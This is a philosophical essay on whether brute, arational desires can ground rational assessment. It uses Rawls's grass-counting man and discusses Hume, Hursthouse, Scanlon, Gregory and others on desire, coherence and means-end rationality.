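# Arational and irrational goals: whether a brute desire can ground a rational assessment of an agent

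## The question and its terms

People pursue some goals for reasons and others, apparently, just because they want to. A goal is irrational when it comes from responding badly to reasons, or when it conflicts with the agent's beliefs or other intentions. Other goals seem to rest on a desire that the agent has for no reason and that serves no further desire. Philosophers sometimes call these goals arational, meaning neither rational nor irrational, though they don't all use the term in the same way. They disagree about whether anyone can criticise such a goal and whether the desire alone justifies what the agent does to achieve it. The dispute belongs to the philosophy of practical reason, which studies how reasons bear on what people want, choose and do.

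### The man who counts grass

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. The man is otherwise intelligent and supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls defines a person's good by the plan of life the person would choose if he deliberated well and foresaw the consequences accurately. He also makes a separate psychological claim, that people tend to prefer activities that draw on more of their abilities. He uses the grass counter to show that the definition would hold even if this claim were false. If it is the man's nature to enjoy counting grass and nothing else, and there is no feasible way to change him, then a rational plan for him will centre on counting, and counting is good for him.

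This is a verdict about what is good for the man, and it can be disputed even on those terms. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Happiness* (1998), J. P. Griffin supposes that the man makes no logical error and accepts that his totals are useless and interest nobody. Griffin still calls the aim crazy, and doubts that achieving it would in itself improve the man's life, beyond sparing him the tension of a frustrated desire. But what is good for the man is a separate question from whether his desire to count is open to rational criticism, or gives him any reason to count. Four versions of the man help in answering the second question.

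The plain counter closely resembles the man in Rawls's example. He enjoys counting grass and wants to do it only for its own sake. He has no answer when asked what the totals are for, and he does not feel that he needs one.

The mistaken counter believes that his counting will cure his sick sister. All his evidence is against this, since he has counted for a year and she is worse. If he gave up the belief, he would stop counting tomorrow.

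The reluctant counter judges that he ought to stop. He sincerely thinks his family has a better claim on his time, but the next morning he is out on the grass counting again.

The joyless counter wants to count but, unlike the man in Rawls's example, takes no pleasure in it. He also sees nothing good in counting, and stopping would not distress him.

### Desires and goals

A desire is a state of mind that usually shows itself in several ways at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who desires tea. She tends to make herself a cup, she finds the thought of it pleasant, her mind keeps returning to it, and it seems to her a good idea. Theories of desire differ over which of these is essential, and the answer determines whether the joyless counter has a desire to count. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to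 take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about, so he does have one. If desiring were instead a disposition to take pleasure in a thing, or a belief that the thing is good, he would have no desire to count, and the description of him would contradict itself. So anyone who takes his case seriously is using "desire" in the action-based sense, or in some looser sense that requires neither pleasure nor approval.

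The joyless counter has more than a tic, because his behaviour depends on his beliefs about where the grass is. When the park closes, he looks for another lawn. A woman with a stutter has a tendency to stutter, but nobody infers from this that she wants to.

Some desires depend on others. In *Irrational Desires*, Hubin (1991) gives the example of a person who wants to turn on the tap because she wants a drink of water and believes that the tap will supply it. Her desire to turn on the tap is derived, while her desire for water is normally brute (Hubin's own word is "basic"). Whether a desire is brute depends on its present relation to the person's other attitudes, not on its origin. Hubin imagines someone who has come to associate taps so strongly with cool drinks that she now wants to turn on taps as such. Her desire is brute even though it began in thirst. Similarly, the plain counter's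 desire may have a causal explanation, such as a childhood spent with a father who kept cricket pitches, and still be brute. The mistaken counter's desire is derived, because it depends on his wish for his sister's recovery and his belief about the cure. Rawls considers another derived version, in which the man acquired an aversion to human company early in life and counts grass to avoid dealing with people.

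Derived desires can form long chains. Derek Parfit, in *Rationality and Reasons*, describes someone who wants medical treatment to restore his health, health to finish a great work of art, and the work to win posthumous fame. If he wants the fame for its own sake, the chain stops there, and Parfit calls that desire intrinsic. An intrinsic desire need not be brute if Parfit is right that a thing's features can give people reasons to want it for its own sake, because someone who wants it for those features has a basis for wanting it. Hubin thinks that there are no such reasons, only causes, so for him every desire at the end of a chain is brute.

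"He wants it for no reason" does not imply "there is no reason to want it", though the two are easy to confuse. A thirsty man does not ordinarily base his desire for water on a reason, yet his dehydration is a reason for him to drink. Calling a desire brute describes how someone holds it and leaves open whether there is a reason to want its object.

A goal is an end that the agent has taken up and is disposed to plan and act for, so wanting something is not enough to make it a goal. Brunero, in *Two Approaches to Instrumental Rationality and Belief Consistency*, borrows the example of a desire for the immediate end of global warming. A person who believes this is impossible can want it but cannot intend it. The plain counter, by contrast, has a goal once he divides the park into squares and turns down paid work on dry days.

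Adoption is the step from wanting something to having it as a goal, and it need not be a decision. The man might resolve one evening to count the whole park, or commit himself by promising a friend the total. Or he might count one square on the way home, then two, and eventually arrange his week around the lawns without ever deciding to.

### Reasons and rationality

The word "reason" has two uses, and the difference between them matters for the grass counter. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an attitude or an act. A motivating reason is what actually moves the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity may both count in favour of it and be what moves her. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax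 because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks, which is not a normative reason for her, as minister, to do so.

Sometimes an agent has a motivating reason but no normative reason. Parfit imagines falsely believing that his hotel is on fire and jumping into the canal. The belief moves him and may make it rational to jump, but no fact counts in favour of jumping. The mistaken counter is in a similar position, since the thought of a cure moves him but his counting will not produce one. The important difference is that the counter holds his belief against his own evidence.

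Philosophers also distinguish two kinds of rationality. One, structural rationality, is coherence among an agent's own attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of a person who intends to shop for groceries today, believes that to do so she must get on her bike now, and does not intend to get on her bike. The fault lies in the combination rather than in any one attitude, and an observer can see it without any view about whether she ought to go shopping.

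Substantive rationality consists in responding correctly to the normative reasons one has. A man who stakes his life savings on a horse race is substantively irrational even if his intentions are coherent. If a diner's fish contains salmonella and she has no way of knowing it, there is a decisive reason for her not to eat it, but she does not have that reason, so she is not irrational for eating it. Some philosophers would reserve the word "rational" for coherence and say only that the gambler acts against his reasons. The wider usage suits a discussion of goals better, since a goal can be faulted either for incoherence or for going against the agent's reasons.

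The reluctant counter's failure is structural. He intends to count but judges that he ought not to, and we can identify this conflict without deciding whether his judgement is correct. The mistaken counter's failure is substantive and begins with his belief. He may still be coherent, since he wants his sister to be well, believes that counting will help, and counts. The plain counter has no false belief and no internal conflict, so if something is wrong with him, it must be what he wants. The same is true of the joyless counter. He sees nothing good in counting, but that does not amount to judging that he ought not to count, so he does not have the reluctant counter's conflict.

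### Three questions in one

Whether a brute desire can ground a rational assessment of an agent involves at least three questions: whether the desire itself can be criticised as irrational, whether it can set the standard for judging the agent's other choices, and whether it can justify adopting a goal. Answering one of these does not settle the others.

Take the standard first. Suppose that the plain counter has made it his goal to count the north lawn before the mowers come on Friday. He believes that he must start today, and he does not intend to start. Instrumental rationality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines it, is a matter of adopting suitable means to one's ends, and by that measure he falls short just as the shopper does. His end rests on nothing but wanting. So a brute desire can supply a standard for other choices, at least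 once the agent has adopted its object as a goal. (A passing fancy that he never took up would not make him incoherent for staying at home.)

The philosopher Stephen Darwall devised a case to block the inference that he had a reason to count the lawn. Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible, believes that this means using a cleaver, and does not intend to use a cleaver. Jo is incoherent. But if the incoherence showed that Jo had a strong reason to use the cleaver, then anyone could create reasons for murder by deciding to commit one. Philosophers call this result bootstrapping, and most who discuss it want to avoid it. Darwall's answer is that the demand for coherence implies nothing about what reasons there are. Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, writes that someone who decides to give up smoking would be rational to stop buying cigarettes, but that if the means to an end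 are wicked or crazy, one ought not to take them. Someone who intends to count the lawn but has not started can become coherent either by starting or by dropping the goal, and coherence does not favour starting.

Whether a goal is open to criticism is also a separate question from whether neglecting the means to it is incoherent. A goal can easily be criticised for its effects. In Hubin's example, a desire to watch the late show every night may be irrational because it hinders things that matter more to the person. If counting costs the plain counter his mathematical fees, he may likewise have reason to rid himself of the desire, but while he keeps the goal, it is still incoherent of him to neglect the means. Hubin goes further and holds that the desire still counts towards the rationality of acts that satisfy it. He calls a desire that has lost this power "rationally impotent", and a desire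 that one would be better off without need not be impotent. The disputed criticism is that grass is simply not worth counting, whatever the desire's effects. A critic who thinks so could still agree that the man was incoherent for not starting on the north lawn.

Suppose instead that the plain counter's desire is not open to rational criticism. That would not justify his goal either, since a sneeze is not open to rational criticism and does not justify anything.

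Even when a goal is justified, the desire for it may not be what justifies it. Parfit points out that having a desire often makes other things true, for instance that fulfilling it would be pleasant or that frustrating it would be distressing, and he holds that these further facts give the person reasons. Someone can therefore defend the plain counter's goal by appealing to his enjoyment rather than his desire. That defence is not available for the joyless counter, who gets no pleasure from counting and would feel no distress at stopping. Unless counting has some merit that he has missed, only his desire is left to supply a reason. He is the hardest of the four to imagine, but the most useful for considering whether a desire alone can justify a goal.

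Assessing any one of these goals does not settle whether the man who has it is rational. Rawls's counter is paid to do mathematics, and the mistaken counter, who is wrong about lawns and illness, may judge almost everything else soundly.

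## What separates arational goals from irrational ones

A critic who calls the plain counter irrational has to criticize the desire itself. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argues that nobody can do this. His argument fails, though its conclusion may still be true.

### Hume's argument

"Passion" is Hume's word for emotions and desires alike. The argument has four steps.

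1. A passion does not represent anything. It is an "original existence" and not a copy of something else. An angry man's anger no more refers to another object than his thirst does, or his being over five feet tall.
2. To be contrary to truth or reason, a thing must be a copy that disagrees with whatever it copies.
3. So no passion, taken by itself, can be contrary to truth or reason.
4. Judgements do represent things, so a passion is unreasonable only when a false judgement accompanies it.

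Hume allows that a passion can be called unreasonable only when someone fears or hopes for something that does not exist, or chooses means that will not work because he is mistaken about causes and effects. Even then, strictly speaking, the fault lies in the judgement. Where there is no such mistake, the understanding "can neither justify nor condemn" the passion. Hume accepts that it is therefore not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, or to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger some slight unease.

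The mistaken counter fits this account well. Hume observes that his longing for a fruit ends as soon as someone convinces him that it does not taste as good as he thought, and the mistaken counter would likewise stop if he gave up his belief about the cure. But a false belief can be reasonable, as in Parfit's case of the hotel fire, so Hubin restates the account in terms of irrational belief. A desire to wear a garlic necklace is derivatively irrational if it depends on an irrational belief in vampires.

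The reluctant counter is harder for Hume, since the counter acts against his own judgement and yet no false judgement accompanies his desire. Hume says that preferring what I acknowledge to be my lesser good is not contrary to reason. He also explains why such people seem to be in conflict with their own reason. Some desires, such as kindness to children, are calm and cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for reason. On this view, the reluctant counter's concern for his family is a calm desire that a stronger one overrides each morning. Anyone who still thinks he is incoherent has grounds to suspect one of the four steps.

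A defender of the argument can concede that a desire for tea is about tea, even though this may make the first step look like the weak one. Scarantino and Nielsen (2015), in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, describe a distinction that many philosophers now draw between two directions of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to fit it. Nobody would call the desire for tea false because the pot is empty. So a desire can have content without being a copy, which is all the argument needs.

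The argument fails at its second step. According to Hubin, Hume assumes that the only kind of rationality is theoretical, which concerns truth and evidence. Parfit objects that there are reasons for acting as well as for believing, and so there is also practical rationality. Hubin agrees, and thinks that stating the assumption is nearly enough to refute the argument.

Hubin considers a reply on Hume's behalf, that practical rationality might be real but reduce to theoretical rationality, so that an action is irrational only when the agent has irrational beliefs about its effects. He responds with the case of a gambler who cares only about winning and knows that the events he is betting on are independent, yet bets in a way that would make sense only if one event affected the next. For example, the gambler might back tails after a run of heads while knowing that the run makes no difference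 to the next toss. His betting is irrational even though none of his beliefs is.

Hume's remark about choosing means insufficient for one's end does not cover this case, because he is describing an agent who is deceived about causes and effects, and the gambler is not deceived. If Hume dropped that condition, he would be admitting that something can be contrary to reason without misrepresenting anything, and his argument depends on denying this. The remaining reply is to deny that the case is possible. Hubin notes that philosophers who define beliefs and desires by behaviour often give this reply, because on their view a man who bets like this does not really believe that the tosses are independent.

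Intentions support the same conclusion as the gambler example. The shopper with the bike misrepresents nothing about her errand, yet her intentions are incoherent. Desires may or may not be open to similar criticism. Hubin rejects Hume's argument but accepts most of Hume's position, and he still holds that no brute desire loses its power to make actions rational.

### Actions done for no reason

Rosalind Hursthouse made "arational" a technical term by applying it, in 1991, to actions rather than goals. Her examples, as Scarantino and Nielsen report them, include kicking a door in anger, jumping up and down for joy, rumpling someone's hair out of love, gouging holes in a hated person's picture, and covering one's face in the dark out of shame. She argues that in most such cases the agent acts intentionally, would not have done so without being in the grip of an emotion, and does not act for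 a reason.

Hursthouse argues against the theory that every intentional action comes from a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it. For example, a man presses a switch because he wants light and believes that this will produce it. Philosophers call the theory Humean, but it concerns how to explain actions, not whether anyone can criticise desires. Hursthouse accepts that the man who kicks the door wants to kick it, but she thinks he has no belief that kicking it will achieve something he values. A defender of the theory might say that he believes it will express his anger or give him pleasure, but people often kick doors with neither aim. She does not say the same of everything people do out of emotion, since someone who runs from a bull wants to stay alive and believes that running will help.

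Michael Smith replied that she had overlooked an obvious belief. On his account, a grieving man rolls around in his dead wife's clothes because he wants to and believes that he can do it just by doing what he is doing. This explanation fits all her cases, but it explains very little. Smith himself calls the result "distinctly unsatisfying" and adds that grief, by its nature, disposes people to such desires. Bennett (2016), in *Expressive Actions*, points out that without this addition we would still ask why the man wanted to do it.

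Peter Goldie tried to make the desires easier to understand. Suppose that Jane hates Joan and scratches the eyes out of Joan's photograph. Goldie thinks Jane really desires to scratch out Joan's own eyes, which her hatred is enough to explain. Civilised constraints hold her back, so she imagines doing it instead, and her attack on the photograph expresses that wish. Adam Kovach and Craig De Lancey object that she could imagine attacking Joan and still do nothing to the photograph. Goldie concedes that kicking a table in anger has no such symbolic link to what the angry person wants, and that Hursthouse's explanation is probably the right one there.

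Other philosophers side with Hursthouse and try to explain how an emotion could produce an action directly. Sabine Döring holds that the feeling in an emotion moves people to act. Grief presents a death as a loss, and since nothing can undo the loss, it gives the griever no end to pursue, but the feeling may still drive him to act. Scarantino and Nielsen ask why this feeling should move anyone when many others, such as the feeling of air from a ceiling fan, need not. They propose that emotions are tendencies to act that take priority over whatever else the agent is doing. Anger, for instance, is a tendency to attack. In some arational acts the agent pursues the emotion's own goal, while in others he redirects the emotion towards something else, much as animals do when two drives conflict.

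Scarantino and Nielsen also argue against Smith that the desire and belief cannot be what makes the widower's act emotional, because a man with a fetish could roll around in the same clothes from the same desire and belief without any grief. Smith can accept this, because he cites the desire and belief only to explain why the rolling is something the widower does and not something that happens to him. Their better example is a man who, enraged at a dog that attacked his daughter, keeps shooting it long after it is dead. A desire to kill the dog would have ended when it died, so it cannot explain the later shots. Smith could answer that the man now wants to keep shooting, but if the only evidence for that desire is that he is still shooting, it does little to explain why he is.

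Bennett, by contrast, denies that these acts are done for no reason. When his grandfather died, he and his brothers decided to carry the coffin. He finds that neither custom, nor concern for their mother, nor a wish to communicate something to the other mourners fully explains why. Carrying the coffin also seemed a fitting way to honour the dead man and do justice to their loss. That counts in favour of the act even though the act is not a means to anything further. Similarly, he thinks, someone who ruffles a child's hair is expressing a sense of how much the child deserves affection. The funeral is a favourable case for this view because the brothers thought about it beforehand, whereas few people deliberate before kicking a door. Bennett does not claim to have explained everything that people do out of emotion.

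Smith and Bennett are answering different charges. "He did it for no reason" may mean that no desire and belief led to the act, or that the agent saw nothing in favour of it. Smith's reply deals only with the first charge. That charge doesn't apply to the plain counter, who wants to count and believes that walking to the park will let him, though he can say nothing in favour of counting.

An act can be arational in Hursthouse's sense and still be open to criticism as irrational. Bennett agrees with her that arational acts are not irrational simply because they express emotion, but he notes that some are irrational anyway, as when a person in a temper destroys something he loves. So "arational" in her sense does not mean "neither rational nor irrational".

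### Three senses of "arational"

Philosophers who call a desire or goal arational may mean any of three things. A desire is *unreasoned* if the person does not hold it on the basis of any reason. It is *exempt* if it is the kind of state that reasons do not bear on. It is *optional* if reasons do bear on it but neither require nor forbid it.

The term "unreasoned" extends Hursthouse's idea from actions to attitudes, and every brute desire is unreasoned by definition. It can be hard to tell whether a particular desire is unreasoned, because people can respond to reasons without being aware of them. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, imagines that Ayesha surprises herself by kissing Tom to console him. She knows what the kiss is for, but at first she cannot say why it should console him, and has to work this out as she would for somebody else. So a man who cannot say why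 he counts grass might still have a reason he has not noticed. The example stipulates that the plain counter has no reason, but a real person's silence would only be evidence that he had none.

T. M. Scanlon's notion of judgement-sensitivity provides the most useful test of whether a state is exempt from rational assessment. An attitude is judgement-sensitive if an ideally rational person would form it on judging that there was sufficient reason for it, and would lose it on judging that there was not. Belief, intention, fear and admiration pass this test, but hunger does not, because an ideally rational person could still be hungry after deciding that there was no reason to be. Fogal and Risberg similarly say in *Coherence and Incoherence* that hunger and pain are not states we can have reasons for or against, and that they cannot cohere or conflict with other attitudes.

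The fact that a desire is unreasoned does not show that it is exempt from rational assessment. Suppose that a man is convinced, on no evidence, that his train leaves at noon. His belief is unreasoned, but the timetable still bears on it, and we criticise him precisely because he has no basis for it. So there can be reasons for or against an attitude that someone holds for no reason, and the attitude can even be irrational.

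Hubin, who holds that brute desires have causes but no reasons, thinks that desires differ from beliefs in this respect. He may be right, but he needs an argument about desire to show it, and the definition of "brute" does not include one.

Optional and exempt attitudes are both neither rationally required nor irrational, but in different ways, which a distinction from Fogal and Risberg helps to explain. With some opposites, such as "visible" and "invisible", one is merely the absence of the other, and a thing can be neither only if the question does not arise. The fact that two plus two equals four is not visible, but it would be odd to call it invisible. Exempt attitudes are like that fact. Other opposites, such as "pleasurable" and "painful", have a middle ground. Optional attitudes are like a foot massage that is neither pleasurable nor painful, where saying that it was neither tells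 us something about the massage.

Fogal and Risberg apply the distinction to sets of attitudes. They call a set coherent when some of its attitudes support others, incoherent when some oppose others, and neutral when neither is the case. If someone intends to go for a run, believes that he must get out of bed to do it, and intends to get out of bed, his attitudes are coherent. If he intended to stay in bed instead, they would be incoherent. Someone who prefers strawberries to apples, *Star Wars* to *Star Trek*, and talking with people to talking with parrots has a neutral set, because her preferences neither conflict with nor support one another. Fogal and Risberg object that nearly all recent theories would count such a set as coherent merely because it contains no conflict.

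A desire can belong to a neutral set without being optional. Neutrality concerns how a person's attitudes fit together, and Fogal and Risberg are clear that this entails nothing in particular about what she has normative reason to want. A gambler's desire to stake his savings on a horse may form a neutral pair with his taste in films, because the two are unrelated, even though he has excellent reasons not to place the bet. Whether a desire is neutral also depends on which other attitudes it is assessed with. The plain counter's desire is neutral alongside his beliefs about algebra, but it would clash with a belief that he ought not to have it. The work on neutral sets does establish that "neither" can be a proper verdict on attitudes, and not just a refusal to give one.

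So only the exempt and optional senses of "arational" rule out irrationality. An unreasoned goal may still be irrational, and much of the disagreement about brute desire comes from overlooking this.

### Thirst, phobia, whim and the tap

A patient whose surgeon has told her not to drink before an operation may agree that she has no sufficient reason to drink and still be thirsty. Nobody would think her less rational for that, so her thirst is not based on reasons and is also exempt from rational assessment. Some philosophers would say that thirst is only a sensation, distinct from the desire to drink. But Matthen (2023) argues, from what hunger feels like, that hunger is itself a pure desire that does not derive from any other. If that is correct, and if thirst is like hunger, then at least some brute desires are exempt from rational assessment, and Hume was right about those.

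He was wrong to generalise from them. He compares anger to being thirsty, sick or tall, but anger is unlike the others. A woman who discovers that nobody insulted her has a reason to stop being angry, but no discovery could give her a reason to stop being tall.

The exemption does not extend to goals. If the patient plans to slip out to the water fountain, the surgeon can properly ask her to justify the plan. She may answer that she is thirsty, but she has to weigh her thirst against the risk. A goal involves an intention, and intentions are judgement-sensitive even when the desires behind them are not.

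A phobia is irrational, not arational, although it can look exempt from rational assessment because argument has no effect on it. Scarantino and Nielsen describe someone with a snake phobia who may believe that a picture of a snake is harmless and still move quickly away from it. Scanlon's test is what an ideally rational person would feel, and such a person would lose the fear once they judged that there was nothing to be afraid of. The phobia is therefore a judgement-sensitive attitude that is failing to respond to judgement. Fogal and Risberg likewise count fearing what we think we should not fear as a clash between attitudes.

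The case is also awkward for Hume, who claims that our passions yield without opposition the moment we see that they rest on a mistake. This fear persists, and since the frightened person judges the picture correctly, there is no false judgement to blame.

On the other hand, if the person's beliefs cannot affect whatever produces the fear, the fear may be more like hunger than like belief. The answer seems to depend on how narrowly we describe the state, since fear in general responds to judgement but this particular reaction to snakes may not. Either way, a goal that comes from the phobia can be sensible. Someone who plans a route round the zoo to avoid the reptile house spares himself real distress, even if he does not believe that the snakes are dangerous.

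A whim is the most natural example of an optional desire. A man on his way home wants to walk along the top of a low wall. His desire is unreasoned because he has no purpose in it, and optional because nothing requires him to act on it or counts seriously against doing so. The goal is still open to rational assessment, since he would have a strong reason not to walk there if he saw broken glass set into the top of the wall.

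Whims raise a difficulty for the view that all desires are judgement-sensitive. The man may say that he has no reason for wanting to walk on the wall and just feels like it. If we take him at his word, he judges that there is no sufficient reason for his desire, so on this view an ideally rational person in his position would lose it. Yet few people would accept that every whim is irrational. One reply is that the man is speaking loosely, because the walk would be mildly enjoyable and that is reason enough, even if it is not what moves him. This reply works for most whims, but it would not work for a whim that offered no prospect of enjoyment, and the joyless counter has roughly that kind of whim every day.

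The woman in Hubin's example wants to turn on taps as such. An old association with cool drinks caused this desire, which has no present basis. Suppose she and a thirsty man both learn that the water is off. He loses interest in the tap, because he wanted it only for the water, but she still wants to turn it on. If the old association were her present reason, she would be making the same kind of error as the mistaken counter, clinging to a means that no longer served its end. But turning on the tap is no longer a means to anything she wants, so she is not making that error and her desire is simply unreasoned.

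Her history does not settle whether the desire is exempt from rational assessment, because conditioning can produce fears as well as cravings, and fears are judgement-sensitive. Hubin would say that reasons bear only on the effects of having the desire. Someone who thinks that desires should respond to judgement would say that it ought to fade once she sees no value in turning on taps, and that if it persists, she is more like someone with a phobia than someone who is thirsty. Whether the desire is optional depends on whether a tap with no water in it could be worth turning. But if she starts planning her walks to pass as many public taps as possible, she has adopted a goal, and like the thirsty patient she can no longer claim that reasons have no bearing on what she is doing.

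## How adopting a goal can be irrational

Most goals that people call irrational are faulty because of how they relate to the agent's evidence, a belief she has since given up, her judgement about what to do, or another of her desires. A critic can point out such a fault without taking a view on whether the goal itself is worth pursuing.

### Evidence, belief and judgement

The mistaken counter's fault begins with his belief that counting will cure his sister, but he could be going wrong in more than one way. Perhaps he overrates his evidence because he remembers two good days she had in the spring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar mistake by a baseball fan, who believes that the Orioles will win today because she overestimates how strongly her evidence supports it. She responds badly to the evidence, but none of her attitudes conflict with each other. If the counter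 believes in the cure while admitting that the evidence is against it, two of his beliefs do conflict. Or he may believe in the cure because he cannot bear not to. The wish and the belief might then each be harmless, but forming the belief from the wish is irrational.

Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), uses "irrational" more narrowly. He applies it to people whose attitudes fail to follow their own judgements about reasons, such as someone who keeps a belief that he judges he has good reason to reject. By this standard, the man who overrates his evidence is mistaken, perhaps foolishly so, but not irrational. A charge of irrationality in Scanlon's sense is hard to dismiss, because the person already accepts the judgement that he is failing to follow. However, his usage also implies that someone who never makes such judgements can hardly be irrational at all.

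The reluctant counter is irrational even in Scanlon's sense, since he judges that he ought to stop and goes on counting. Philosophers call this akrasia. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denied that akrasia is possible, and anyone who agrees must say that the man does not think his family has the better claim, at least not when he walks out to the grass. Nomy Arpaly accepts that akrasia happens but doubts that it is always irrational. If the man's family has drummed the judgement into him because they resent every hour he spends away from home, his desire to count may be a better guide to what he has reason to do than his judgement. His attitudes would still conflict, but it would no longer be obvious that he should resolve the conflict by giving up counting.

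A goal can also outlast the belief that supported it. In *Structural Rationality in Desire*, Alex Gregory (2025) imagines that he wants pleasure, believes that CoffeeWorld sells pleasant coffee, and so wants to go there next week. A friend tells him that the coffee is awful, and he believes her but does not connect this with his plans. He says that the coffee is bad when asked about it, but still says yes when asked separately whether he wants to visit CoffeeWorld next week. If he were asked both questions together, he would probably notice the problem and give up the visit.

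Several philosophers, including Michael Smith, hold a theory of desire that rules this case out. They think that a derived desire is just a brute desire and a belief about means, suitably connected, so it could not survive the loss of the belief. They might say that Gregory now wants to visit CoffeeWorld for its own sake. But unlike the desire of Hubin's woman to turn on taps, his desire would vanish if someone reminded him about the coffee, so it is not a desire to visit for its own sake. Or they might say that only an intention remains, since people often keep their intentions without reconsidering them. Gregory answers by changing the example so that CoffeeWorld is in a distant country he will never visit. In that version he never intended to go, but he can keep wishing to after he learns the truth.

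A third reply, which is harder to dismiss, is that the old belief may survive too, guiding him whenever he thinks about next week, while the new one guides him whenever he thinks about coffee. In that case his beliefs are inconsistent, but his desire is not irrational. Gregory's other argument does not depend on this case. A shopper can remember that she wants milk without remembering what she wanted it for, which is easiest to explain if the desire for milk is a separate mental state.

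### Preferences that go in a circle

The plain counter might have incoherent preferences about where to count even though none of his beliefs or judgements is at fault. Suppose he prefers counting the north lawn to the south lawn, the south lawn to the river bank, and the river bank to the north lawn. He holds a permit for the north lawn. Someone who knows his preferences offers to exchange it for a permit for the river bank if he pays a penny, and he accepts. He pays another penny to exchange the river bank permit for one for the south lawn, and another to exchange that for one for the north lawn. He now has the permit he started with and is three pence poorer.

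Philosophers call this a money pump. Some think such preferences are irrational because they lead to this loss, but many reply that the loss only reveals the irrationality, since hardly anyone will ever meet a trader who knows their preferences so well. Gregory gives an example of a cycle that does the agent no harm. If the counter prefers the cricket pitch to all three other places, and the pitch is always open, the cycle never affects what he does. Gregory thinks it is still irrational.

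Fink (2023), in *The Essence of Structural Irrationality*, instead proposes that attitudes are irrational together when they cannot all succeed. A belief succeeds only if it is true, and an intention only if the person carries it out, so at least one of two contradictory beliefs or intentions must fail. For preferences, Fink assumes that anyone who desires one thing more than another would drop the preference on discovering that the first did not have more of some property, such as goodness. He does not specify the property, but whatever it is, the north lawn cannot have more of it than the south, the south more than the bank, and the bank more than the north.

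This explanation probably does not cover brute preferences. If the counter prefers one lawn to another for no reason, perhaps nothing he could discover about the lawns would change his mind. By Fink's second measure, a preference fails if the person ends up with the option he likes less. But if the counter stays at home and counts none of the three lawns, all three of his preferences pass. Fink accepts a similar result for preferences that consist in conditional intentions, and calls it a considerable drawback of the simple version of his account. So on that version, a cycle of brute preferences might be irrational only for someone who has to choose one of the options.

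### Wanting the means

People can want incompatible things without being irrational. Someone may want to go to the dentist and also want not to go, and both desires are reasonable because the visit will hurt but do her good. Intending both to go and not to go, however, would be incoherent. This difference may be one reason philosophers who write about coherence have concentrated on belief and intention. In *Norms for pure desire*, Verdejo (2020) describes a widespread, broadly Humean consensus that desires as such are free of rational norms, but points out that the general demand for coherent attitudes seems to apply to them too.

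Gregory argues that it does, and that the clearest case is the relation between ends and means. His first formula is roughly this:

*Rationality requires that (if you want E, and believe that M is a means to E, then you want M).*

Someone who wants beer and believes that the pub has some should want to go to the pub. This kind of requirement applies even when the person has no decision to make. Gregory imagines that Sarah wants to avoid unnecessary pain and learns that some people are about to drag her to the dentist to have a healthy tooth removed. She has no say in the matter, but she would still be irrational if she were indifferent to whether they left her alone.

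The brackets in Gregory's formula give the requirement wide scope, so it covers the whole combination of desires and belief. Suppose a man wants to harm his wife and believes that lying to her employer would do it. He can satisfy the requirement by coming to want to tell the lie or by ceasing to want to harm her. Without the brackets, the formula could be read as having narrow scope, so that if you want E and believe that M is a means to it, rationality requires you to want M. On that reading, the man would be rationally required to want to tell the lie.

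Defenders of narrow scope, among them Mark Schroeder and Niko Kolodny, object that the wide-scope requirement treats two different changes of mind as equally rational. It is ordinary reasoning to want to go to the pub because one wants beer, but it would be peculiar to stop wanting beer merely because one has no desire to go to the pub. The usual reply is that the requirement only forbids a combination of attitudes, and that further rules govern which attitudes a person may base on which. This seems right, although it means that the wide-scope requirement only partly explains how a rational person changes her mind.

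The formula is also too demanding as it stands. Gregory imagines someone with a mild desire for shorter fingernails who knows that a chainsaw would shorten them. He hardly seems irrational for having no desire to use one. Gregory therefore applies the requirement only when the person attends to the fact that the thing is a means to something he wants. He places this condition outside the brackets because, if it were inside, a person could become coherent by thinking about something else.

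A further change deals with means that defeat their purpose. Suppose that a woman wants money only because she thinks it will make her happy, and sees that a well-paid but miserable job would bring her money. The first formula would require her to want the job. Gregory therefore restricts the requirement to ends that the person wants ultimately, and not merely as a means to something else. With both changes, the formula becomes:

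*If you attend to the fact that M is a means to something you want, then rationality requires that (if you ultimately want E, and believe that M is a means to E, then you want M).*

If Hubin is right that every ultimate desire is brute, this last change means that only desires the agent has for no reason can make it irrational not to want something as a means.

John Broome has a counterexample to any requirement of this sort, and Ralph Wedgwood endorses it. In it, you are hungry, want to be rid of your hunger, and believe that killing yourself would get rid of it. Surely rationality does not require you to want to kill yourself. Gregory makes four replies. First, the requirement applies only if you attend to this way of ending hunger, which few people ever do. Second, if you do attend to it, the required desire is very weak, and your other desires easily outweigh it. Third, you could also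 comply by giving up the desire to be rid of hunger, which is easy to confuse with the more sensible desire to be full. Fourth, the desire to be rid of hunger probably derives from a desire for food, in which case it is not ultimate and does not require you to want anything.

The replies about fullness and food depend on special features of hunger and work less well for toothache. Wanting a pain to stop is a good candidate for an ultimate desire, and there is nothing wrong with having it. On Gregory's view, a man with toothache who reflects that the dead feel no pain would have to want death a little or be slightly incoherent. Gregory accepts a similar result elsewhere. He allows that someone who wants a bigger house, and notices that his father's death would pay for it, is under some rational pressure to want his father dead. He says this sounds outrageous mainly because the desire should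 be so weak that mentioning it at all would suggest it mattered. Readers who deny that rationality calls for even a faint desire of this kind will think Broome's objection survives.

### How strongly to want the means

The requirement becomes more specific when it takes strength of desire into account. Gregory describes, without committing himself to it, the natural rule that the strength of a derived desire should equal the strength of the desire for the end multiplied by the person's credence, or degree of confidence, that the means will lead to that end.

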